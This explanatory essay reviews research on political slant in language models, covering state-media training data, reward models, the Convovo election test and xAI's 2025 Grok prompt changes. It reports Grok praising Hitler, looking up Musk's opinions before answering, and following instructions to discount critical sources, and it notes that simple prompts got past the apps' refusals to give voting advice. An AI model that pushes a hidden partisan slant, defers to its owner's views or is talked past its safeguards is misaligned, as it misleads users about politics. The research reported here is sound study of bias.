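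Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more favourable to those associated with economic strategy and central planning. They were also on opposite sides of the Chinese group in how much they favoured the United States and Europe over China and Russia. Both companies are very large and answer to the same government, so national origin cannot explain the difference. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was aiming at the Chinese market, while Alibaba wanted Qwen to do well on international leaderboards. This explanation is based on customers, like Gentzkow and Shapiro's account of newspaper slant, and it doesn't require the two companies' staff to disagree.

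The German model Teuken supports the title's claim better. Its developers' stated aim was to reflect European values better than models centred on English do, and in French and Spanish it was a clear outlier at the progressive end. The result fits that aim, but the aim is a policy and is little evidence of the developers' personal beliefs.

### The title and the evidence

The published version of *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* has the same title as the 2024 preprint by Buyl and colleagues, covers the same models and people, and reports the same main findings. The preprint described the scores as "moral assessments", but the published paper mostly calls them sentiment, which is closer to what the second question measured.

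The journal version also lists more limitations. Nobody systematically checked the tags that GPT-4 assigned. All the requests came from a server in Belgium, and some companies may give different answers in different countries. The preprint said that errors in the tags would weaken the statistical significance of the findings, but the published paper says they would not. The preprint was probably right about random errors, because putting people in the wrong group reduces the measured difference between groups.

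Buyl and colleagues did not measure any creator's ideology. Their study has no survey of staff, no record of owners' opinions and no information on who wrote the training examples. They infer that design choices matter as well as language, but those choices include selecting training text, which can affect a model's slant whatever the selector believes. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that models from different places and companies describe political figures differently, often in ways that fit the makers' surroundings.

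### Swapping countries in a conflict

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) provides a check on how much a model's country of origin matters. It tested seven open-weight models from the United States, France and China on pairs of imaginary legal cases. In each pair, country A attacks country B in one version and B attacks A in the other, with every other fact the same. The model had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, or defend one of the countries. A model that calls the attack a "security operation" in one version and an "invasion" in the other has treated the countries unequally.

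The study used 5,600 pairs of prompts. Some pairs named countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine or China and the United States. Others named France and Germany or two invented countries. These served as a control, since two long answers always differ somewhat, whichever countries they are about. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers in each pair and gave 0 to 3 points each for inequality in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame, for a maximum of 15.

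All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the control countries. The extra inequality ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma to 2.11 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Abboud and colleagues found that some models refused the task, or rejected its premise, for only one of the two countries, and that this explained much of their inequality.

The scores did not divide neatly by country. On the pairs in conflict or tension, the two most uneven models were Chinese, a Qwen model at 4.96 and MiniMax's at 4.95, but OpenAI's smaller model came next at 4.53. OpenAI's larger model was the most even of the seven, at 2.87. The 1.66-point gap between the two OpenAI models was about four-fifths of the gap between the most and least even models, so differences such as size and training can matter almost as much as all the differences between an American developer and a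 Chinese one. The scores measure how unequal the treatment was, not which country benefited, so a high score for a Chinese model does not mean that it favoured China.

### What donations reveal about designers' views

To test directly how far AI systems' political slant and stereotypes come from their designers, researchers would need to know what the designers believe. There is no good survey of AI companies' staff comparable to the surveys of journalists, so the main evidence comes from American campaign finance records, which list donors' employers.

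These records suggest that technology workers mostly support Democrats. In *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, Pardes and Burke found that 15% of political donations by employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta went to Republican candidates or committees in a midterm cycle, apparently 2022. That was a larger share than in the previous two cycles. But these companies employ many people who don't work on AI.

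Donation records for AI companies mostly reflect what donors think about regulating AI. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 donations to campaigns by Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. OpenAI employees had made 162, worth more than $300,000. Anthropic's staff gave the most to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, Democrats known for state laws on AI safety. The record of a donation to Bores doesn't show whether the engineer who made it is a committed progressive or cares only about AI safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, which Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) describes as bipartisan.

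A few donors also account for most of the money. Transformer reports an average of more than $12,500 per donor at Anthropic, which implies only about 70 donors. Mission Local found that one engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had given $250,000 of a total of at least $320,000. People who give this much are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. The filings list occupations, but many of the Anthropic donors in Transformer's tables appear only as "member of technical staff", which doesn't show whether they helped shape a model's political answers.

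The filings also have gaps and errors. Transformer notes that they list individuals only once their donations reach $200, and that they listed one person as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of donations even though that person had left in 2024. Foreign staff without permanent residence cannot legally donate, which excludes many AI researchers. The filings also do not cover the opinions of outside raters, or of developers in China, Russia or the Gulf.

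Executives may donate to gain access rather than to express a belief. Kent Walker, a Google executive, gave $3,500 each to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, and Haley Stevens, a Democrat running for the Senate, according to Transformer's list of donations by Google employees. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, points out that Google gave $1 million to Donald Trump's inauguration while asking for exemptions that would let it train models on copyrighted material.

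OpenAI is the clearest case of a model's slant not matching a company leader's donations. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $50 million to MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future, according to Mission Local's analysis of federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. MAGA Inc. supports Trump, and Leading the Future backs candidates of both parties who are friendly to the AI industry. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leaned left more consistently than any other model in the *Washington Post*'s test.

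A defender of the title could reply that the staff's views matter more than a company president's, because presidents don't write training examples. Some OpenAI employees did disagree with Brockman. Sixteen of them gave $86,000 to Bores, while a committee funded by Leading the Future spent $6 million opposing him. But if staff at all the leading American companies lean towards the Democrats, their politics can't explain why Google's models seem so much more neutral than OpenAI's.

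Most models share a political lean. According to Stanford's business school, even Democrats noticed a slant in the answers of seven of the eight companies that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested. The staff's politics might still explain this shared lean, but Chinese models are a problem for that explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly as one-sided as GPT-5.5 in the *Post*'s test, and its developers in China are unlikely to be American Democrats. They may have used much of the same English text as American companies, or trained their model partly on American models' answers. Either would spread a similar slant without any agreement between the developers.

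### Choosing candidates in the 2026 midterms

A test in October 2026 found an unusually sharp difference between two companies' models. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American elections for Congress and state governor. Convovo instructed the models to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". The models could search the web, and each answered three times per election.

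The headline result was that GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. Those percentages leave out refusals and other candidates, as 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report, makes clear from Convovo's public data:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Total answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Chose a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
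| Chose the model's more frequent party | 1,082 Democrats | 952 Republicans |
| Share of two-party choices | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| Share of all answers | 75% | 66% |

Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the models weren't simply naming the likely winner. But a forced choice shows only how consistently a model leans, not how strongly, since a model that found Democrats very slightly preferable in every race would choose them every time.

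OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface and a prompt that required a recommendation, so the test "doesn't reflect the experience people have" with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's experiment, ChatGPT almost never endorsed a candidate when ordinary users asked for voting advice, which supports OpenAI's objection. Parikh replied that simple prompts later bypassed the apps' refusals and produced largely the same choices. The lean might also affect answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. The Convovo result is therefore good evidence about the models, though it only weakly indicates what most users see.

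Turning off web search affected GPT and Grok differently. In a sample of 30 races, with the candidates' names supplied, GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and refused in the other five. Grok refused in 27 races and chose the Democrat in the other three. 林 reports that in the full set of 479 races, Grok refused all three times in 441 and GPT in 43. Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is in the model itself, while Grok's depends on what it looks up. With search on, Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%.

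That conclusion is firmer for GPT than for Grok. A model that refuses to choose may still have a preference, and supplying the names changed both the question and the search setting. Each request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens, or pieces of text, that the researchers had not written and could not see. This text may have been harmless technical instructions, or it may have been guidance on politics and sources.

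Grok's choices fit the politics of its owner, Musk, whose support for Republicans in the 2026 elections comes to more than $445 million, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in Bot Mutiny. GPT's choices, however, run against Brockman's donations to MAGA Inc. Two companies are too few to show whether leaders' politics influence their models. Evidence that Musk or xAI's staff had chosen Grok's sources or written political guidance into the hidden text would be much more informative than the size of Musk's donations.

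## Training experiments that trace where a slant enters

OpenAI's and xAI's models differ in their training text, staff, raters, rules and customers, so comparing the two can't show which of these matters. A training experiment changes one thing, keeps the rest, and measures the answers again:

effect of a change = slant of the model trained with it − slant of the same model trained without it

If two models start out identical and go through the same training except for one change, any difference between them must come from that change or from chance. Outside auditors never have such a comparison.

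The second model needs some training too, because almost any extra training can change a political score. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that quiz scores changed after further training on ordinary language tasks such as summarising. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers ended up far from the original model's, but usually close to each other. Anyone who had trained only the Southern model could have mistaken the change for the influence of Southern culture.

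In a well-known early experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng and colleagues gave two older models extra pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning news and forum posts. The models' quiz scores generally moved towards the side the text favoured. Those models were tiny by current standards. Outsiders still can't retrain ChatGPT from scratch, so most experiments use small open-weight models. These experiments can show the effect of a kind of training, but not what a company did.

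### State media in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked whether a government can influence foreign chatbots just by controlling its own press. They ran six studies, five of them about China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some newspaper articles.

The first study looked for this material in CulturaX, a public training collection made from web pages. The researchers had 530,694 scripted newspaper articles and another 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared these with the collection's 189 million Chinese documents by counting five-word sequences. If **u** and **v** are the lists of counts for two documents, then

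similarity = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

This score is 0 when the documents share no sequence and 1 when they use the same sequences in the same proportions. The researchers counted 0.2 or more as a match. They set this fairly low threshold because web pages surround an article with menus and advertisements.

About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese collection and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The match rate was close to the overall rate for pages about football or the weather, but rose to between 3% and 24% for documents that named particular leaders or political institutions, which could do most to shape political answers. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text.

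Companies don't publish their training text, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the first ten words, and checked whether the models produced something very close to the rest. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. They could hardly have done this without training on the phrases or copies of them.

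The third study, the training experiment, used Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. The researchers gave one copy extra pretraining on scripted articles, a second on unscripted articles from the state-controlled press on the same topics and dates, and a third on general Chinese web text without the state material. All the copies then had the same post-training in English. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a copy that had received no extra Chinese text, and to pick the answer more favourable to the government.

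If the extra text had no effect, each copy would win about half the comparisons. The copy trained on scripted news won almost 80% after only 6,400 articles. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. The gap between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative result, because both covered the same events. Once each copy had trained on 64,000 documents, the researchers asked it in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. The copy trained on general web text answered yes, the one trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

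The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. The experiment put the state articles at the end of pretraining, where text tends to have more influence, whereas in a commercial model's training data they are scattered through a huge collection. Waight and colleagues therefore present the result as a plausible mechanism and don't claim to have reproduced how companies train their models.

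If the mechanism works in commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government when the question is in Chinese than when it is in English, because a model draws more heavily on text in the language of the question. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese and English prompts. The researchers had translated the answers so that the assistants couldn't tell which language each prompt was in. On questions about China, the assistants rated the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. With models as judges, the figure for China was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, both higher than for the smaller models in the same families. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions from real users.

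Unlike Buyl and colleagues' regional averages, this comparison keeps the company fixed and changes only the language. The views of OpenAI's staff can't explain why the same model is more favourable to Beijing when it answers in Chinese. But the company also matters. When both models answered in the same language, DeepSeek's R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o was on 99% of the questions.

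Chinese writers might also praise their government without a script, so in the last study the researchers looked beyond China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, which makes the local press a likely source of text in that language. They asked about each country's leaders and institutions in the national language and in English. The less free the country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured the government compared with those in English. In countries with a free press, the answers differed little between the two languages, or the English ones were slightly more favourable. The pattern did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China, so it is not just that some languages produce warmer answers.

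Waight and colleagues accept that this last result is a correlation, since countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. They also say that they could identify only part of the text that governments influence, and that nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without that text. Their main tests used models from 2024 or earlier, although they repeated three of the studies with newer ones. They argue that one explanation fits all six studies together better than any rival does, and the experiment in the middle of the series makes that case much stronger than correlations alone would.

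The work is the clearest example of a slant that a company's designers neither share nor intend. It also links press bias to AI bias, because an article that a government dictated to a newspaper can change what an American chatbot tells someone who has never seen that newspaper.

### Politics in the base model

Text from the American web could give models a political slant even though no government controls it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open-weight models and used two other models to classify each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

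| Training text | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
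| Preference data | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

In all six collections, over 90% of documents were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones. The classifier also tended to mislabel left-leaning documents as neutral, so the true imbalance may be larger.

The researchers then measured where the training text and the models stood on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. Their positions correlated at 0.88 on average. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 in the base model and rose to 0.96 after training on example answers. These figures are imprecise because they cover only eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues stress that they do not show that the text caused the models' positions. A causal test would be to rebalance the text and train the models again.

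The pretraining collections came from different organisations, which filtered the web in different ways, yet their stances on the eight issues were nearly the same (an average correlation of 0.96). This suggests that the lean comes mostly from what people publish online and not from how any one team filtered it. Developers have far more control over the post-training data, which contains less political material than the pretraining data, though that material is more one-sided.

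Stereotypes also seem to enter early. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), Yahia, Zhou and colleagues tested more than 780 model versions saved at different points in training. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose fastest during the first 7% of pretraining and changed little in post-training.

They also compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining text. Removing Reddit from one collection brought the gender scores closer to balance but moved the race scores in opposite directions on two tests. Ten other models differed only in the random numbers that set up their training. Their scores varied by about 4 percentage points overall and by 19 for stereotypes about physical appearance. Some differences between models are therefore due to chance, and a developer who deletes a source to fix one stereotype can't be sure it will work.

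### Before and after post-training

Earlier studies pointed to post-training as the source of the political lean. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models tended to be further right and moved left after developers tuned them. In 2024 Rozado found base models near the centre of standard political tests and the finished assistants to their left, but warned that base models often gave incoherent answers, which can look moderate. In the same work, Rozado moved a model to chosen points on the political spectrum by training it further on partisan examples, so the final position is fairly easy to change.

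In *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (2025), Neuman, Coleman and colleagues concluded that post-training usually increases a liberal lean. Much of their evidence came from asking seven models to estimate how they would have answered without post-training. Those estimates are nearly worthless because a model has no record of its earlier state. The researchers also tested one model directly, giving 12 ideology scales to the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The post-trained version was 11% more liberal on average.

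That average depends heavily on one scale, a set of statements about women. The base model chose "strongly agree" for every statement and the post-trained model disagreed with them all, a gap of 95% of the scale's range. Without that scale, the average difference falls from 11% to about 3%, and scores on four of the remaining 11 scales moved in the conservative direction. The base model may also have tended to agree with statements whatever they said, which would look like sexism on this kind of test.

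In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the same two versions but let them finish sentences in their own words. The base model took sides, though not always the same one. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and predicted that Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, would be a disaster. The post-trained version gave several perspectives or a neutral description for every political prompt.

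Tam also looked inside the models. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, Tam had earlier found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. If **h** is the activity for a prompt and **w** is that direction, the prompt's partisan score is

*s* = **h** · **w**

Across 84 prompts, the scores spanned 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the post-trained one. The direction was still there, so post-training seems to have stopped the model from using its partisan knowledge without erasing it. A conversation that reveals the user's party might lead the model to use that knowledge again, which fits the shifts Törnberg and Schimmel found. But Tam found the direction in the post-trained model, so the base model's scores are harder to interpret.

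Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from tests that force a choice. This can't be the whole explanation, because Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's respondents saw a left lean in free text from newer models. But it helps explain why post-training can make the same model look more liberal on a questionnaire but more neutral in prose.

Ceron and colleagues found a weak political lean in most base models, in the same direction as in the finished models. They collected 2,160 answers to each statement, varying the wording and instructions, and a single run through a quiz would easily miss such a weak lean. Post-training probably makes an existing lean firmer and more consistent, at least in OLMo 3, the only model whose post-training data they could examine.

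### What a few hundred examples can do

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested how far a slant in the example answers can spread to other subjects. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position, in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked each copy about other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment.

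On a scale from 0 to 1, the copy trained on right-leaning economics moved 0.19 to the right on these other subjects, and the left-trained copy moved 0.17 to the left. Because the questions and the amount of training were the same, the slant of the answers must have caused the opposite movements. The right-trained copy also became more likely to choose "right" when asked which way to turn at a fork in the road. Under leading questions, some copies endorsed racial pseudoscience or political violence, though the training answers never mentioned either.

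Training examples that are not about politics can also shift a model's political slant. GPT-4.1 moved left by 0.15 after training on fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human resources consultant who sees individual complaints as signs of wider problems. Someone could write such answers without thinking of them as political, yet they could change what the model says about crime.

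A company's real training data is less uniform than this. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-trained copy kept about half its shift, and the right-trained copy kept a clear shift in only two of ten subject areas. Answers written in a chatty assistant's tone had weaker effects than academic ones, and Google's open-weight Gemma 3 moved much less than GPT-4.1. The researchers chose the slant themselves, so the experiment can't show that any company's staff have passed on their own slant.

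Training on the balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Graham and colleagues think this is because "balanced" economics still has right-wing associations by the model's standards. The same shift would happen if GPT-4.1 started to the left of balance and the training moved it towards the middle.

### Slant in the models that score answers

After the example answers come the ratings, and the second model that learns to predict them is called a reward model. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, a study from MIT, tested reward models directly. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic, and measured

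bias = (average score of left statements − average score of right statements) / standard deviation of the scores

Three existing reward models, all trained on ordinary preference data, scored the left-leaning statements higher. Training an assistant to maximize those scores would tend to move it left, even if nobody had written a rule about politics.

Raters' politics might explain this, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models without the raters' preferences, teaching them only to tell true statements from false ones. They used three sizes of base model and four sets of facts about science, well-known people and everyday life, and took out the few examples that touched on politics. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher, usually by a wider margin when the base model was larger.

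The cause is unknown. Simple word patterns, such as false statements and right-leaning ones both using "not" more often, explained the result for only one of the four sets of facts. GPT-3.5 may also have written more convincing arguments for the left, which would affect every reward model in the study.

### Why post-training might favour the left

The simplest explanation for the lean is that raters reward opinions they share. The results from the three ordinary reward models are consistent with this, but also with a lean that was already in the base model. The models trained only on facts show that a lean can appear without political preferences from raters. They don't rule out an effect from raters, because none of these experiments retrained a model on ratings from people with different politics.

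Raters also follow instructions, and Neuman and colleagues think these matter more than "the personal preferences of programmers". In their account, Western organisations tell raters to reward inclusive answers that avoid harm or judgement, so a conservative rater who follows the codebook would push the model the same way as a liberal one. But the study has no data on programmers or codebooks, and it relies partly on models' descriptions of their own training. OpenAI and Anthropic also ask for political balance in their published principles. If rules cause the lean, they are more likely to be rules about respect and safety, whose writers may not have intended a political effect.

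In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) makes the stronger claim that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. In practice, making a model harmless means training it to avoid hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment, which are central concerns of progressive ethics. Loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives tend to value more, hardly appear in developers' guidelines. Hagendorff also concludes that researchers who call the lean a defect are arguing against safety training.

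Avoiding harm does overlap with left-leaning views, but training a model to avoid harm doesn't necessarily make it lean left. Americans in two surveys judged Google's models close to neutral, and Google also trains its models to avoid harm. Avoiding harm doesn't settle most political disputes either. Opponents of abortion believe that it kills a child, and supporters of tougher sentencing want to protect victims, so a model would also need some view about which harms count before avoiding harm made it lean left.

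The timing is also a problem for Hagendorff's argument, which assumes that the lean enters in post-training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested OLMo 3.1 32B at each stage and found that its preference for harmless options rose sharply when developers trained it on preferences between chat answers. In the smaller OLMo 3 model that Ceron and colleagues studied, political stances already leaned the same way before that stage. Harmlessness training could still have strengthened that lean, but it can't have created it.

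Hagendorff's argument from honesty is stronger. Denial of climate change and of the benefits of vaccines is more common on the far right, so a model that is accurate on these subjects will disagree with the right more often. That disagreement is not a fault to correct. But if accuracy explained the whole slant, training on facts should favour the left most where the facts are clearest. Fulay and colleagues found that reward models trained for truthfulness preferred the left-leaning statement about three times as strongly on labour unions as on climate change, and preferred the right-leaning one on the death penalty and taxes. Whether unions should have more power depends largely on values, so accuracy alone cannot explain these results.

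### Training for consistency

A developer can reduce a slant without knowing where it came from. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, did this by rewarding a model for treating the two sides alike. They began with unequal treatment that is easy to miss in a single answer. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of Christianity's harms when asked to attack that religion, but when asked to attack Islam, it declined and offered a narrower critique, blaming governments and extremists.

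The researchers measured two things across 50 pairs of opposing topics, such as gun control and gun rights. One was whether the tone and framing were equally fair to both sides, and the other was whether the answers were helpful. Rewarding only even framing would teach a model to hedge everything, while rewarding only helpfulness would teach it to write propaganda for whoever asked. For prompts about framing, they therefore multiplied two scores:

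reward = balance score × helpfulness score

To score balance, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, then judged where the answer from the model being trained fell between them. Answers at the midpoint scored highest. A perfectly balanced answer that said almost nothing received very little reward, as did a useful answer that favoured one side. On a separate set of prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

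Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts. As judged by GPT-5.5, Qwen's score for even framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the larger commercial models they tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, reached 47.4% and 87.6%. On Anthropic's test of paired political requests, which was not used in training, Qwen went from 82% to 98%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 91%. Using a system prompt to tell Claude models to be even-handed worked less well, because it made their framing more even but their answers less helpful by about the same amount.

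Even after training, the judge found some unequal framing in at least 38% of the paired answers. The tests used single requests about mostly American disputes, so they can't show whether the model would stay balanced in a long argument with a user. The midpoint can also be slanted if one of the two answers that define it is more extreme than the other. If Gemini writes a mild left-wing answer and an extreme right-wing one, a model trained to land halfway between them will learn a right-wing slant and still be scored as perfectly balanced. Phan and colleagues checked several models' sample answers for this problem before choosing Gemini's, but they have not yet tried the method with human-written examples.

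## Deliberate changes by companies: Grok, Grokipedia and rules on balance

When a company changes a working product on a known date, outsiders can compare its answers before and after, as economists compared local news before and after Sinclair bought the stations. Unlike an audit, this comparison can show what caused a slant. If a slant appears when staff add an instruction and disappears when they remove it, the instruction caused it, whatever the training text contains.

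The comparison only works if outsiders know what changed. Timoneda could show that Grok 4.3 handled abortion differently from Grok 3, but not why, because xAI had replaced the whole model. A new system prompt is a much smaller change, and the best-documented examples are those xAI gave Grok in 2025.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

In February 2025, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found that it had instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and "thought it would help". Babuschkin said that Musk wasn't involved and that xAI had reversed the change, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

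In May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. Musk and Trump were promoting the unfounded claim that such a genocide was taking place. On 15 May xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

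If xAI's accounts are accurate, these are unusually clear cases of individual employees putting their own judgement into a chatbot against company policy. But xAI had an obvious interest in blaming an individual.

Musk complained that Grok was too progressive. In June a user objected to Grok's statement that right-wing violence in the United States tends to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. He also asked people on X, the social network he owns, for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that covid vaccines had killed millions.

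Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, notes that such claims had to be substantiated. An update two months earlier had only told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism. xAI took it offline and withdrew the instruction for a few days. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The timing suggests that the new instruction was a cause, but probably not the only one. In May, Grok had already cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and an expert interviewed by Czopek also pointed to its training on posts from X. As with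 Google's image generator in 2024, a general instruction had effects far beyond what the company said it wanted.

xAI released Grok 4 the next day, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation. When someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. On 15 July the company added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's own analysis, not from the "stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

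An owner's opinions could hardly reach a chatbot's answers more directly, but on this account Grok looked for them without being told to. Reporters can also guess what a proprietor wants without being told. Musk may also influence Grok's answers through the material it finds. Bot Mutiny reports that X appeared in the search results for 41% of Grok's answers in Convovo's election test of October 2026.

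### The New York Times test

Because xAI had published its prompts, the *New York Times* could test Grok with the old ones. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its programming interface. Each time, they included a system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date.

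Some of Grok's answers changed completely between versions of its prompt. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok replied under the 16 May prompt that it couldn't say "without neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents. Under the 8 July prompt, it said that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but under the 11 July prompt it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

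The changes went in both directions. The first update after the antisemitic posts moved the answers sharply to the left, and xAI reversed that within days, according to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the *Times* as quoted by FlowingData (2025).

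Those totals are weaker evidence than they look. More than half of 41 is at least 21, and a third is about 14. If prompt changes moved answers at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in ten. The better evidence is that the direction of the shifts varied by subject, and that some answers changed in line with specific instructions.

xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without the instructions used in the public one. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. So in the summer of 2025, most of the difference between the public Grok and its rivals came from a few sentences of instructions that staff could edit in minutes. Musk's ownership had apparently not given the underlying model very different politics, perhaps because xAI had trained it on much the same kind of text as other companies used.

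Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that it was unclear whether Musk was behind the changes. He probably was, since the new prompt followed a complaint and a promise to fix Grok. heise adds that Grok sometimes seemed to adopt Musk's wording soon after he promised a fix. xAI could change the answers everyone got on X with one edit to the prompt, whereas Sinclair had to buy stations to shift local news to the right.

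But the instructions gave only crude control. They covered which sources Grok should distrust and what tone it should take, but didn't list the positions Musk wanted, and the gap between its economic and social answers grew. Later that summer, Americans in the repeat of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey still rated Grok the furthest left of the major models. That survey and the *Times* may both be right, because a test that runs the model without its public instructions could miss any slant they add.

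xAI's promise to publish its prompts did not make every later change visible. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a statement that presented migration as a genetic threat to ethnic groups, which biologists reject. In late October and early November 2025, Grok 4's website gave it anything from 10 to 92 out of 100. A week or so later it gave between 70 and 75 every time. The average through the programming interface was 24.8 on both occasions. On 7 November Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation.

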